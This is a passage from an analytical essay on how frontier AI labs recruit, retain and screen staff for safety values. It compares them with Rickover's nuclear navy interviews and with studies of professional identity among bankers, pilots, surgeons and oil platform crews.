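The retention gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is tiny. DeepMind also reportedly stopped some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they left, while still paying them, which makes leaving less attractive. Growth may distort the comparison too, because a fast-growing lab's recent recruits have had less time to leave. If 2% of recruits left every month, 89% of those hired six months ago would still be there, but only 78% of those hired a year ago.

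Growth affects Zeki's ratios even more. A lab's arrivals per departure equal 1 + *g*/*d*, where *g* is the year's growth and *d* is the number of departures, both as a share of staff at the start of the year. If departures were 10% at every lab, the growth rates in the table alone would produce ratios of about 16 at Anthropic, 11 at OpenAI and 4 at DeepMind. The reported ratios are further apart, so Anthropic probably does lose a smaller share of its staff. But a good part of its lead comes from fast hiring, which depends on money and customers as well as on its appeal to recruits.

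SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. If these are simple head counts, these ratios, too, depend partly on the size of each lab. Suppose one lab has 4,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 2% of each move to the other. 80 people go one way and 20 the other, a ratio of 4 to 1, although neither lab is more attractive.

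Even a perfect count of moves wouldn't show why people moved. Mission clearly mattered to some. Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a startup named after its safety mission, left for Meta. Among people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which has never had a reputation for caution.

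The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. None of these reasons concerns safety. Top researchers also told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

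These figures fit the pull of a rising company better than they fit mission or pay alone. In 2025 Anthropic had a safety mission, shares that might rise sharply and a model that programmers loved, so nobody can tell which of these attracted the engineers who joined. If Anthropic's shares fell by half and a rival's models were clearly better, the people who still applied would be a good sample of those who come for the mission. Even then, the prospect of "affecting the future of humanity" would attract both people who want to build powerful AI first and people who want to slow it down.

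### Whether worried people should join at all

The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe leads some people to want to work at a frontier lab and others to refuse to.

People who refuse to work at AI labs argue that most of the jobs help the lab build more powerful models sooner and leave less time to make them safe, whatever the employee's intentions. An engineer does this by making training more efficient, and a salesperson by winning a big customer. Refusers also fear that very high pay and confident colleagues, rather than good arguments, would wear down their concerns. The German finding that people in similar occupations grow more alike gives this fear some support, although it was about personality rather than views on risk.

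The case for joining is most convincing for safety work. Researchers inside a lab can study the newest models, often with far more computing power than outsiders have, and can talk to the people who write the release rules. A careful lab may also influence its rivals. Fore reports that Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices led them to choose Anthropic, and that he says rivals often respond by looking at those practices. This is Amodei's own account, and it supports choosing carefully between labs more than it supports joining one.

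People who join often say that someone else would take the job anyway. This is partly true, but the lab presumably chose them because the next candidate would do the work a little less well. That candidate would probably worry less about the dangers too. Someone who refuses therefore makes the lab slightly slower and slightly less careful. Which effect matters more depends on how scarce that person's skills are and whether anyone at the lab would listen to their concerns. An average engineer who would help decide on releases has a better case for joining than a brilliant one with no say over them.

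Each person's choice about where to apply also changes the mix of applicants at the labs. For example, three labs might each have 1,000 applicants, 200 of them worried about AI risk. If half of the worried people refuse to apply anywhere, their share at each lab falls from 20% to 11%. If instead all 600 apply only to the lab with the best reputation for safety, they make up 43% of its applicants, and the other two labs get none of them. This concentration may reduce risk if the most careful lab sets the standard for the others, but may increase it if the least careful lab is the one that would cause a disaster.

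A common compromise is to accept safety jobs and refuse all others. This avoids most of the harm that refusers worry about, but it concentrates the worried people in one department and keeps them off the teams that train models and set release dates. A lab staffed this way could employ many worried people and still send only one of them to the launch meeting, as outnumbered as the risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story.

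## How labs screen candidates for values

A lab can try to find out how applicants would behave when safety conflicts with something else they want. The best-known attempt to do this for a dangerous technology was in the US nuclear navy, whose founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, personally interviewed every officer who entered the program until he left in 1982.

### Rickover's interviews

Rickover's organization, Naval Reactors, designed the reactors for the Navy's ships and trained the people who ran them. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, a man who was deputy manager of Naval Reactors in the early 1960s describes how it chose officers. Ship's officers normally had to come from the top half of their class, and engineers for headquarters from the top tenth. Three experienced staff members then interviewed each candidate, and each wrote an assessment without comparing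 notes. Rickover read the assessments, held his own interview and made the decision.

The interviewers had no fixed questions or criteria. They tried to tell whether good grades came from reasoning or memory, because an officer might have to think through an emergency nobody had planned for. They also looked for hard work, technical interest and an intention to stay in the Navy. Krahn, a former engineer on the staff, ranks forcefulness with intelligence and common sense as the most important qualities in *Naval Reactors (NR)*.

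Rickover himself tested whether people would tell the truth under pressure. He rebuked evasive candidates and disliked answers shaped to please him. According to Business Insider's *This Legendary Admiral Had A Ruthless Approach To Job Interviews*, he seated people on chairs with shortened front legs, with the sun in their eyes. One young officer told Rickover that he would rather study in Switzerland. Rickover dismissed him, then dismissed him again when he came back a few days later having changed his mind. Two days later, the officer learned that he had been accepted. The deputy manager thought Rickover had liked his independence. Another candidate convinced all three interviewers of his dedication to the Navy, but Rickover then found out that he spent his weekends in Boston selling stocks and bonds.

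Rickover's screening did not test attitudes to safety directly. He seems to have assumed that able, honest and hardworking people would run a reactor safely once trained. An AI lab that copied him would ask less about AI risk and more about things candidates would rather not admit.

The interviewers also caught problems that did not appear in written records. The Navy once proposed an officer with uniformly outstanding reports as second-in-command of the nuclear carrier *Enterprise*. The interviewers found him dull, and he had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. The deputy manager phoned the commander who had rated him outstanding. The commander admitted that he had seen little of the man, did not think highly of him, and had not felt justified in spoiling his record. References for engineers who move between AI labs may well be inflated out of the same politeness.

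Officers who got through all this then trained for a year. They spent six months studying subjects such as reactor physics and metallurgy, then six months at a working reactor, where they learned every job, including those of the enlisted crew. Krahn reports that roughly 10% of trainees failed academically, with fewer officers than enlisted sailors failing. Those who passed had to qualify again on their own ship and take further exams to become chief engineer or captain. Headquarters examined reactors on ships and kept its own representatives at shipyards and factories.

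Krahn writes that Naval Reactors has built and safely operated more reactors than any other American program, and the Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. Krahn thinks selection was probably the most important part, because no amount of training would make an unsuitable person fit for the job. But we can't tell from this record how much selection contributed, because every officer who ran a reactor had passed the interviews, the courses and the exams, and nobody Rickover rejected ever ran one for comparison. The reactors also had to be able to shut down safely even with one control rod stuck. Both accounts come from people who worked in the program, and the deputy manager writes that Rickover used nuclear safety to defend his interviews against critics in the Navy.

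The loss of the submarine *Thresher* suggests that safety depended heavily on things other than Rickover's interviews. It sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, under officers whom Rickover had approved. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to surface. The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which requires documented checks on every part that keeps water out. In the half-century before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received its full SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole decline in losses, but Rickover's interviews were already in place when the *Thresher* sank.

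Naval Reactors also came to prefer recruits straight from college, whom it could train in its own way. AI labs often hire experienced engineers from one another, and those engineers bring habits they learned elsewhere, so the interview matters more.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic's culture interview is the best-documented values screen at an AI lab. Axios reports that every candidate has one, conducted by an employee nominated for the task. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions, not a full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

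Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". Two former employees told Axios that the interview did not always include the question about the shares. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, show that candidates were being asked it in 2025. The shares were valuable enough by then for the answer to matter.

Huxiu's *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026), a secondhand account in Chinese, adds that the interviewer can come from any department and has a veto. Someone from marketing could reject an engineer who had passed every technical round. If this is right, Anthropic treats values as a requirement that technical skill can't offset, which is stricter than counting them as one part of a total score. A veto also makes each interviewer's mistakes more serious.

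Anthropic is hiring too many people for one person to interview them all, as Rickover did. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish summary of a Business Insider report, says that Dario Amodei spends 40 to 50% of his time on talent and culture. But the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, a net gain of more than 200 people a month. Many interviewers must therefore apply the standard, and their questions vary. Anthropic could check how consistently they apply it by having two interviewers assess the same candidates separately and counting how often they agree.

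It is unclear what the share-price question measures. A candidate usually owns no Anthropic shares and can easily say that it would be fine for them to lose their value. An employee whose shares are worth millions may feel differently. The question is also about accepting a decision the company has already made, and an employee who would calmly accept a shutdown might never argue for one.

The question may be useful even if every candidate gives the expected answer. Recruits learn from it that the company might sacrifice their wealth, which makes it harder for them to complain later that they weren't told. It may also put off some people who care mostly about money, as Anthropic's refusal to match Meta's pay does.

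One applicant wrote on Blind that they had honestly told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they wrote. An anonymous applicant's impression is weak evidence, but if the interviewer did mark them down, he or she penalized the candor that Rickover was looking for. It might be better to ask what the candidate would find hardest to give up, since anyone who says "nothing" is probably not telling the truth.

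### What other labs look for

OpenAI's *Interview guide* also lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the qualities the company looks for, and recommends reading its charter. The guide describes introductory calls, a skills assessment, and four to six hours of final interviews that focus on the candidate's area of expertise. It does not mention a separate round on values. In July 2025 the company's head of recruiting advised candidates to prepare a thoughtful answer about why they wanted to join, according to an OpenAI advice sheet (2025).

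Google DeepMind's clearest documented check comes before the interviews. In its guide for candidates, the company tells employees who refer someone that they must be able to vouch for that person's work and "alignment to our mission and values". A referrer who has worked with someone for years knows more about them than an interviewer can learn in an hour. But people mostly refer friends and former colleagues, who tend to resemble them.

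Musk's company xAI describes an almost purely technical process. xAI's *Build AI that advances humanity* lists a statement of exceptional work, a short screening interview and then technical interviews. The coaching firm Exponent writes in *xAI interview process* that the first call with an engineer is the closest thing to a behavioral round, and that it doesn't go deep on values. Musk has set out a values screen of a sort, though it isn't about safety. In 2024 he invited people to join if they believed in pursuing truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness", Fortune (2024) reported.

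In May 2026 Musk announced that he would personally read applications to the AI team at his rocket company, SpaceX, that had passed a first check (Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Now Reading All SpaceX Job Applications Himself*). He asked applicants for three bullet points that prove "exceptional ability". Like Rickover, he wants to judge each recruit himself, but Rickover also wanted to know whether recruits would tell him the truth.

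There is no comparable public account of how Meta's superintelligence lab assesses values, if it does. The published guides are also a poor record of how labs screen candidates in practice. An OpenAI interviewer may ask searching questions about safety that no guide mentions, and a Google DeepMind referrer may vouch for someone's values without having thought about them. Anthropic seems to have the most visible screen, though not necessarily the most effective one.

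### Does screening work?

No lab is known to have published a comparison of candidates' scores on values with their later behavior, so the evidence has to come from other workplaces. In *A Meta-Analysis of Personality and Workplace Safety*, Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015) pooled earlier studies and found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, while extraverted and neurotic people behaved less safely. Thrill-seekers were a particular risk. But workers' perceptions of the safety climate explained more of the differences in behavior than their personalities did.

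These results may be misleading for AI labs. In most such studies, safe behavior means things such as following procedures and wearing protective equipment. Agreeableness explained more of this behavior than any other personality trait, which makes sense when safety means cooperating with existing rules. But it could be a weakness in someone who has to tell a room full of colleagues that their launch should wait. Naval Reactors preferred forceful people. In Hendrycks and colleagues' story, the risk officer's successor was more agreeable and approved the dangerous model.

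The design of an interview also affects how much it can reveal. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated that structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules, had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Anthropic's mixture of suggested questions and free conversation probably falls between the two. These estimates concern job performance, which is easier to check than integrity because a manager sees an engineer's code every week but may never see how that engineer responds to a serious warning.

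Candidates can also fake their answers. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, surveyed undergraduate job candidates about their behavior in interviews. More than 90% admitted to some faking, which included mild exaggeration, and between 28% and 75%, depending on the type of faking, admitted to something closer to lying. People faked less when interviewers asked about their past actions than when they asked about imaginary situations. Anthropic's question about a past moral quandary is therefore probably more useful than the one about the share price. However, follow-up questions, which interviewers use to get past rehearsed answers, led to more faking.

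Anthropic has tried to limit the help candidates can get. In May 2025 it asked applicants to write 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?" without using AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Its later guidance, *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, encourages them to use Claude to refine applications and prepare for interviews, provided the ideas and experience are their own. Paid coaches are harder to control. Exponent's *Anthropic culture guide* tells clients to expect several minutes of follow-up on a single question, and says a strong candidate admits mistakes and habitually considers later risks. Kevin Landucci, a Californian career coach quoted by Huxiu, advises showing real discomfort. He suggests choosing a dilemma, such as a disputed decision about user data, that is serious enough to make someone hesitate but does not threaten the company itself. As more candidates follow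 this advice, interviewers learn less from seeing one look troubled.

Interviewers can't count on spotting candidates who pretend to share a lab's values. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which people judged whether someone was lying. The judges recognized 47% of lies and believed 61% of true statements, so they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

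Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lab screens 1,000 qualified candidates for values. Of these, 300 would put safety ahead of the value of their shares, and the other 700 all pretend they would. An interviewer with average skill at detecting lies believes 183 of the sincere candidates and 371 of the pretenders. Sincere people then make up 33% of those who pass, barely more than their 30% share of applicants, and the lab has rejected 117 of them. If half of the 700 instead answer honestly and fail, about 186 pretenders pass and the sincere share rises to 50%, mostly because of those honest answers rather than the interviewer's skill.

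These numbers are probably too pessimistic. Many of the lies in the studies were trivial, and most judges could not ask questions or check facts. An interviewer who spends an hour on a candidate's past decisions should do better. But leaked questions and coaching mean that fewer candidates fail by answering honestly, and the example suggests that a lab depends most on those failures.

Past conduct is harder to fake than an opinion, and it can help predict future misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used public disciplinary records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as putting a client into unsuitable investments, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct,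 so an employer could learn a lot about candidates by checking their records.

Some employers evidently hire people despite past misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Including those who kept their jobs, roughly 70% were still advising clients a year later. The firms that hired the dismissed advisers tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff.

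This is better evidence than the personality studies provide that employers in the same business can end up with different kinds of people, because it concerns conduct that harms customers. It doesn't show how much of a firm's misconduct comes from the people it hires, since firms with more misconduct may also push their staff harder to sell. It also suggests a limit to what one careful employer can achieve. An AI lab that rejects a reckless engineer protects itself, but a less careful lab may hire the same engineer, and it would have no public record of AI engineers' past conduct to check.

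### Hiring people who think alike

Even an accurate values interview could do harm by speeding up the drift toward similar colleagues that Schneider described.

In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) studied how elite American banks, law firms and consultancies chose graduates. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring and observed one firm's recruiting from the inside. Interviewers believed they were choosing what was best for the firm, but they ended up choosing people like themselves. More than half of the evaluators ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. Fit often meant shared hobbies and backgrounds, or whether the candidate would be good company on a long trip.

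Huxiu reports that Daniela Amodei likes to ask candidates what unusual beliefs they hold. She reportedly cares less about the beliefs than about whether candidates can defend them when challenged. In a loosely scripted culture interview, an interviewer could probably easily confuse a well-defended belief with one they happen to share.

Many people who worry about AI risk come from the same circles. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority). Its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A candidate who has spent years in this community knows which dangers a lab's founders take most seriously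 and how they talk about them. An equally careful airline engineer may not, and could seem less concerned about safety as a result.

One researcher told an Anthropic interviewer about concrete, present-day risks, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. According to Huxiu, the interviewer interrupted whenever an answer stopped adding anything new, and seemed to find these concerns superficial. The researcher did not pass. His focus on present-day risks may have been the reason, but there could be another, and Anthropic's account is missing. If interviewers often reject people who think mainly about present harms, the lab will have fewer people likely to notice those harms.

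Staff can also grow more alike after they join. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), reports that Dario Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and talks twice a month, and that these have established "a constellation of beliefs". Someone with unusual views could pass the culture interview and then gradually lose those views.

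Suppose ten people review a model and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular danger. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 97% if they review it independently, but only 30% if they all think identically. Real colleagues are somewhere in between, so a lab that hires only one kind of careful person could miss many dangers that a more varied group would notice.

The best reply to the objection is that someone who notices a danger must still persuade the others to act. That person will find it easier to get a delay if the other nine also think safety should come first. People can share that priority and still disagree about which dangers are real, how likely they are and what to do about them, just as surgeons who all want a patient to live can disagree about whether to operate. Rickover looked for both commitment and independence, and Huxiu quotes Landucci as saying that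 well-argued criticism of Anthropic counts strongly in a candidate's favor.

People who think nobody should build frontier models mostly don't apply to frontier labs, so that view is probably rare inside any such lab, regardless of how it interviews candidates. Employees may therefore often criticize how their lab pursues its mission but almost never criticize the mission itself.

Dario Amodei said on a podcast that he can be "unfiltered" with his staff because the company tries to hire people it trusts (Fortune, 2026). His remark is about his own candor, but how candid his staff are with him matters more for safety.

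A lab could find out whether its staff really disagree by asking everyone, before a release meeting, to write down privately how likely the model is to cause serious harm, and in what way. If estimates ranged from 1% to 40% and staff named different dangers, the shared priority would not have produced a single view. If nearly everyone wrote 5% and named the same danger, there would be reason to worry that it had. Records of past releases would also help, especially any in which objections from outside the safety team changed the decision. So would figures on whether people who criticized the company in their interviews were later promoted as often as others.

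Testing the interview itself is harder, because a lab normally sees only how the people who passed behave. It could hire a random selection of candidates who narrowly failed, hide the interview scores from managers, and compare their behavior with that of the candidates who passed after both groups have worked there for a few years. A lab that believed strongly in its interview might consider it too risky to hire people who failed, but it could start with jobs that give no access to its most dangerous models.

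## How occupational identity affects conduct in banks, cockpits, hospitals and oil rigs

Candidates take a values interview before they have done any of the work. They form much of their idea of a good engineer, banker or surgeon later, by working alongside people who already do the job. If this later learning is strong enough, a lab could make careful hires careless, or the reverse.

### How newcomers acquire a professional identity

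Medical residents are new doctors who work in a hospital under supervision while they train in a specialty. *Socialization, Multiple Identities, and Identity Customization* (Pratt, Rock and Kaufmann, 2003) compared first-year residents in surgery, radiology and primary care. The full study, *Constructing Professional Identity* (Pratt, Rockmann and Kaufmann, 2006), drew on six years of research.

Residents began to rethink who they were when their daily work didn't match their idea of themselves. Surgical residents saw themselves as decisive people who operate, but they spent much of their first year on paperwork and routine care. They had little power to change the work, so they added the skills of a general doctor to their idea of a surgeon, until they could see themselves as the most complete doctors in the hospital. The researchers called this patching. Radiology residents, who could not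 yet do much radiology, used an earlier identity as a splint until the new one was strong enough. Primary-care residents found the work closer to what they had expected, and their idea of it became richer.

Something similar could happen to an engineer who joins an AI lab to make models safe and then spends a year speeding up software. The engineer may quit, or may come to believe that speeding up software is what a safety-minded engineer does. The first assignments a lab gives its recruits may therefore influence them as much as its speeches do.

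According to *Identity Work*, by Sawatsky, Matchett and colleagues, dysfunctional norms and conflicting ideologies in medical training create identity struggles that fall disproportionately on women. Both studies relied on interviews with residents, so they explain how a professional identity forms but can't show whether it changes how doctors treat patients.

### Bankers and coin tosses

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether bankers become less honest when they think of themselves as bankers. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned 61 to answer seven questions about their work, such as their function at the bank, and 67 to answer seven unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online.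 Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew in advance whether heads or tails would win. They were paid only if their winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen person from a pilot study.

The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. The television group reported winning 51.6%, which could be luck. The group that had just been thinking about work reported 58.2%. If people lied only about tosses they had lost, and *m* is the share of those they reported as wins, then 0.5 + 0.5*m* = 0.582, so *m* is about 16%.

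The study assigned questions at random to employees of the same bank, so hiring can't explain the difference between the two groups. If the result is right, an interviewer could judge an applicant's honesty correctly and still be wrong about how that person will behave at work.

When Cohn and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that bankers who had answered the questions about work agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, and those who agreed more also reported more wins. The questions didn't make bankers more eager to be the best or, in a separate experiment, lead them to expect more cheating from colleagues.

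The researchers repeated the experiment with employees from other industries, and with students who answered questions about banking, and neither group cheated more. *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* (Collins, 2022) cites percentages for these groups, taken from the study's supplement, that complicate this finding. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo later ran the experiment at two other banks for *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019).

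| Winning tosses reported | Unrelated questions | Questions about work or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Bank employees, 2014 (128 people) | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Employees in other industries, 2014 (133) | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students, 2014 (222) | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Asia Pacific bank, 2019 (620) | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Middle Eastern bank, 2019 (148) | 54.9% | 56.9% |

The bankers who answered the television questions were the only honest group in the 2014 study. Collins points out that one could just as well conclude that bankers are unusually honest outside work, but he thinks the result is noise. Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, suggest that the television questions may have made bankers more honest. They also point out that bankers probably know the public thinks they cheat, so being reminded of their profession could make them behave as people expect, even if nobody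 at the bank approves of cheating.

Rahwan and colleagues found that answering questions about work had no statistically significant effect on honesty among 768 bankers. Those who answered them reported 54.5% wins, and the others 53.3%. At the Middle Eastern bank, the questions may not have made people think about banking. When 71 participants there completed the fragment "_ _ock" right after the work questions, 47 wrote "clock" and only 2 wrote "stock". The questions did bring banking to mind at the Asia Pacific bank, but still had no clear effect on honesty. Reminding financial regulators in the Middle East and Europe of their profession made no difference either.

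The replication's main weakness is its sample of banks. The researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. In their reply, Cohn and colleagues argued that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to agree. The bank they had studied had faced several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices, as Ritter (2019) reports in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*. They added that this bank did trading and investment banking, which might attract different people. They also said they had never meant to accuse all banks.

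The point about selection is a good one, but the 2014 article did blame "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry". Another objection in the reply was that the first study had become famous. About 30% of the Asia Pacific participants said they knew of such research, but the questions about work had no significant effect on those who didn't, either.

The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggest. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the effect was probably between almost nothing and 13 percentage points in the first study, and between minus 1 and plus 4 in the second. An effect of 2 or 3 points would fit both. Combining the studies, with more weight on the larger one, gives an effect of about 2 points, which could still be due to chance.

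Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Bad bankers no more?* (Huber and Huber, 2020), 415 finance professionals reported one of two numbers, and telling the truth cost them money. According to Collins, they were more honest when the instructions described the task in financial terms.

A brief reminder of their occupation probably changes bankers' honesty only slightly, if at all. Collins, the harshest critic of the experiment, thinks years of work at a bank could still change people. The experiment reminded bankers of their job with only seven questions, which is far less exposure than a career among colleagues. Researchers can't test the effect of a career the same way, because they can't assign people to careers at random.

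### What pilots and surgeons will admit

*Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared occupations whose members had spent years in the job. More than 30,000 airline pilots and 1,033 doctors and nurses in operating rooms and intensive care answered many of the same questions. 26% of pilots agreed with the statement "Even when fatigued, I perform effectively during critical times", compared with 47% of consultant (senior) anesthetists and 70% of consultant surgeons.

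Another statement, that true professionals can leave their personal problems behind when working, was almost directly about professional identity. Agreement was 82% among the surgeons and between 53% and 59% among pilots and anesthesia staff. More than 90% of pilots rejected the idea that junior team members shouldn't question senior ones, but only 55% of consultant surgeons did.

Differences between hospitals and airlines could explain why pilots answer differently, but they can't easily explain the gap between surgeons and anesthetists, who work in the same operating rooms on the same patients. That gap probably comes from the specialties, either because different people choose them or because they teach people different things.

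Surgeons also seemed unaware of how others experienced working with them. While 64% of consultant surgeons reported a high level of teamwork with other consultant surgeons, only 10% of trainee anesthetists reported a high level of teamwork with consultant surgeons. A lab that asked only its senior researchers whether people feel free to speak up could be misled in the same way.

A third of intensive care staff didn't acknowledge that they make errors, and more than half found mistakes hard to discuss. When asked why, 76% mentioned personal reputation, but 71% also mentioned malpractice suits and 63% job security. An occupational identity that made it easier to admit mistakes would remove only some of these reasons for staying silent.

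The survey has weaknesses. It covered operating rooms in 12 hospitals and intensive care staff from one other large hospital sample, only 45 consultant surgeons rated teamwork, and airline response rates ranged from 15% to over 90%. It also measured attitudes, and a pilot who admits that tiredness matters may still fly tired. But such attitudes had predicted cockpit crews' performance in earlier research.

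### How airlines changed their idea of a good pilot

Pilots were not always so ready to admit weakness. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died. According to *Crew resource management in the ICU*, the steep hierarchy in the Dutch cockpit kept the crew from challenging their captain's decision to take off. The following year, a United Airlines jet crashed near Portland, Oregon. Investigators blamed a captain who didn't accept input from junior crew and a flight engineer who wasn't assertive enough.

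NASA researchers found that the human errors behind most crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. NASA held a workshop for airlines in 1979, and United started the first comprehensive American training program two years later. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that the first courses borrowed from management training and tried to correct pilots' personal styles. In one exercise, pilots imagined being stranded on the moon and ranked the supplies they would need. Some pilots called the courses "charm school" and thought the airline was trying to manipulate their personalities.

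Later courses dealt more with flying. They taught crews how to brief each other, keep track of the situation and break a chain of errors, and had them practice in simulators. Some airlines put these behaviors on their checklists. By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues wanted courses to start from the premise that everyone makes mistakes. A crew would try to avoid errors, catch the ones it made, and limit the damage from any it missed. On this view, a pilot who has a colleague check an entry in the flight computer is doing the job well, and so is the colleague who finds a mistake in it.

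Among pilots, accepting one's limits replaced the ideal of a lone expert who never needs help. Sexton and colleagues write that tired pilots who accept their limits tell the crew, ask others to keep an eye on them, and shift some of the workload. They also report that highly effective crews devote a third of their communication to threats and errors, compared with about 5% for poor crews.

Accident rates can't show whether the training worked, because accidents are too rare. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights. It can expect five accidents in ten years, or 2.5 if training halves the risk. But by chance, it would have three or fewer about 27% of the time even if the training did nothing, and four or more about 24% of the time even if the training halved the risk. An AI lab would find it even harder to learn from catastrophes, because it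 hopes to have none.

Researchers therefore studied pilots' attitudes and their behavior on ordinary flights. Both improved after training that included simulator practice and regular refreshers. This is better evidence than a comparison of pilots with surgeons, because researchers measured pilots' attitudes before and after the courses. It is still weaker than an experiment, because airlines didn't assign pilots to training at random and pilots knew what the observers hoped to see.

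Every airline had a few pilots who rejected the training, whom colleagues called cowboys, and extra training had little effect on them. Surveys at several organizations also found that acceptance of the basic ideas declined over the years, even with refresher courses. Helmreich and colleagues suspected that managers and examiners had not supported the training enough, and that courses had moved away from their purpose. When they asked crews what the training was for, a typical answer was that it helped people work together better, with no mention of errors.

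Airlines also began to select pilots for their ability to coordinate with others and learn from mistakes, as well as for their flying skill. Selection and training therefore probably both contributed to the gap between pilots and surgeons in the 2000 survey. A few pilots resisted the training, which suggests that selection still matters when training is good. But the courses changed attitudes among pilots whom airlines had already hired, so new recruits can't explain all of the change.

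Medicine has been slower than aviation to adopt crew training. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* says that this training became mandatory in American civil aviation in 1998, while health care still resembles aviation before the training existed.

### Admitting mistakes on an oil platform

Robin Ely and Debra Meyerson (2010), in *An Organizational Approach to Undoing Gender*, studied an oil company that unintentionally changed its idea of a good worker. During 19 months of research, they visited two platforms in the Gulf of Mexico five times each and interviewed the crews. Another member of the team worked as a production operator for about a month. According to Work in Progress' *Undoing Gender …?* (2011), the researchers also used published studies of other dangerous jobs, such as mining, firefighting and military service.

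About 90% of the workforce were men, and many had been with the company long enough to remember how crews used to behave. Lee (2013), in a summary for Stanford's business school, quotes a manager who compared the old foremen to "a pack of lions". Whoever could outshout and intimidate the rest was in charge. Crews discouraged asking for help or admitting mistakes, so a worker who didn't understand a valve had good reason not to say so.

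In the mid-1990s the company began a large safety program. It taught every worker how to shut down the platform and told them to do so if they thought safety required it. It stopped rewarding "the biggest baddest roughnecks" and promoted people with the skills the job needed. Workers who were too aggressive didn't get promoted, because they discouraged others from speaking up. One platform set up a "Millionaire Club" for people whose mistakes had cost the company a million dollars, and belonging to it was not a disgrace.

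One production operator said the most respected worker was someone who knows what he's doing, or takes the time to find out if he doesn't. Asking how a valve worked could now make a man look more competent. The crews also gave up much of their macho behavior, though the company had never asked them to.

Workers on Shell's new Ursa platform spent about 18 months in emotional sessions with leadership coaches, where they drew pictures of their lives and talked about fear and stress. Control Global's *How the building of Shell Oil's ultra-deepwater Ursa platform* reports that the company's accident rate fell by 84%. Production also reached a record, and workers and managers credited the safety program. The coaching sessions were only one of many changes, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to them.

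The 84% fall in the company's accident rate also took 15 years, according to a Harvard Business Review passage quoted by Donesafe, a safety software vendor. That averages about 11.5% a year. If, for illustration, accident rates across the industry fell by 6% a year over the same period, the company's rate would have dropped by 60% just by following the trend, and its actual rate would still have ended up 60% below that level. The study had no matched company that kept its old culture, so nobody knows how much of the 84% to attribute to the program, let alone to the change in identity.

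Workers may also have stopped reporting accidents, the danger Cristina Banks described, but making mistakes easier to admit should have increased reporting. A bigger limit on applying this evidence to AI labs is that most of these accidents were injuries to individual workers rather than explosions.

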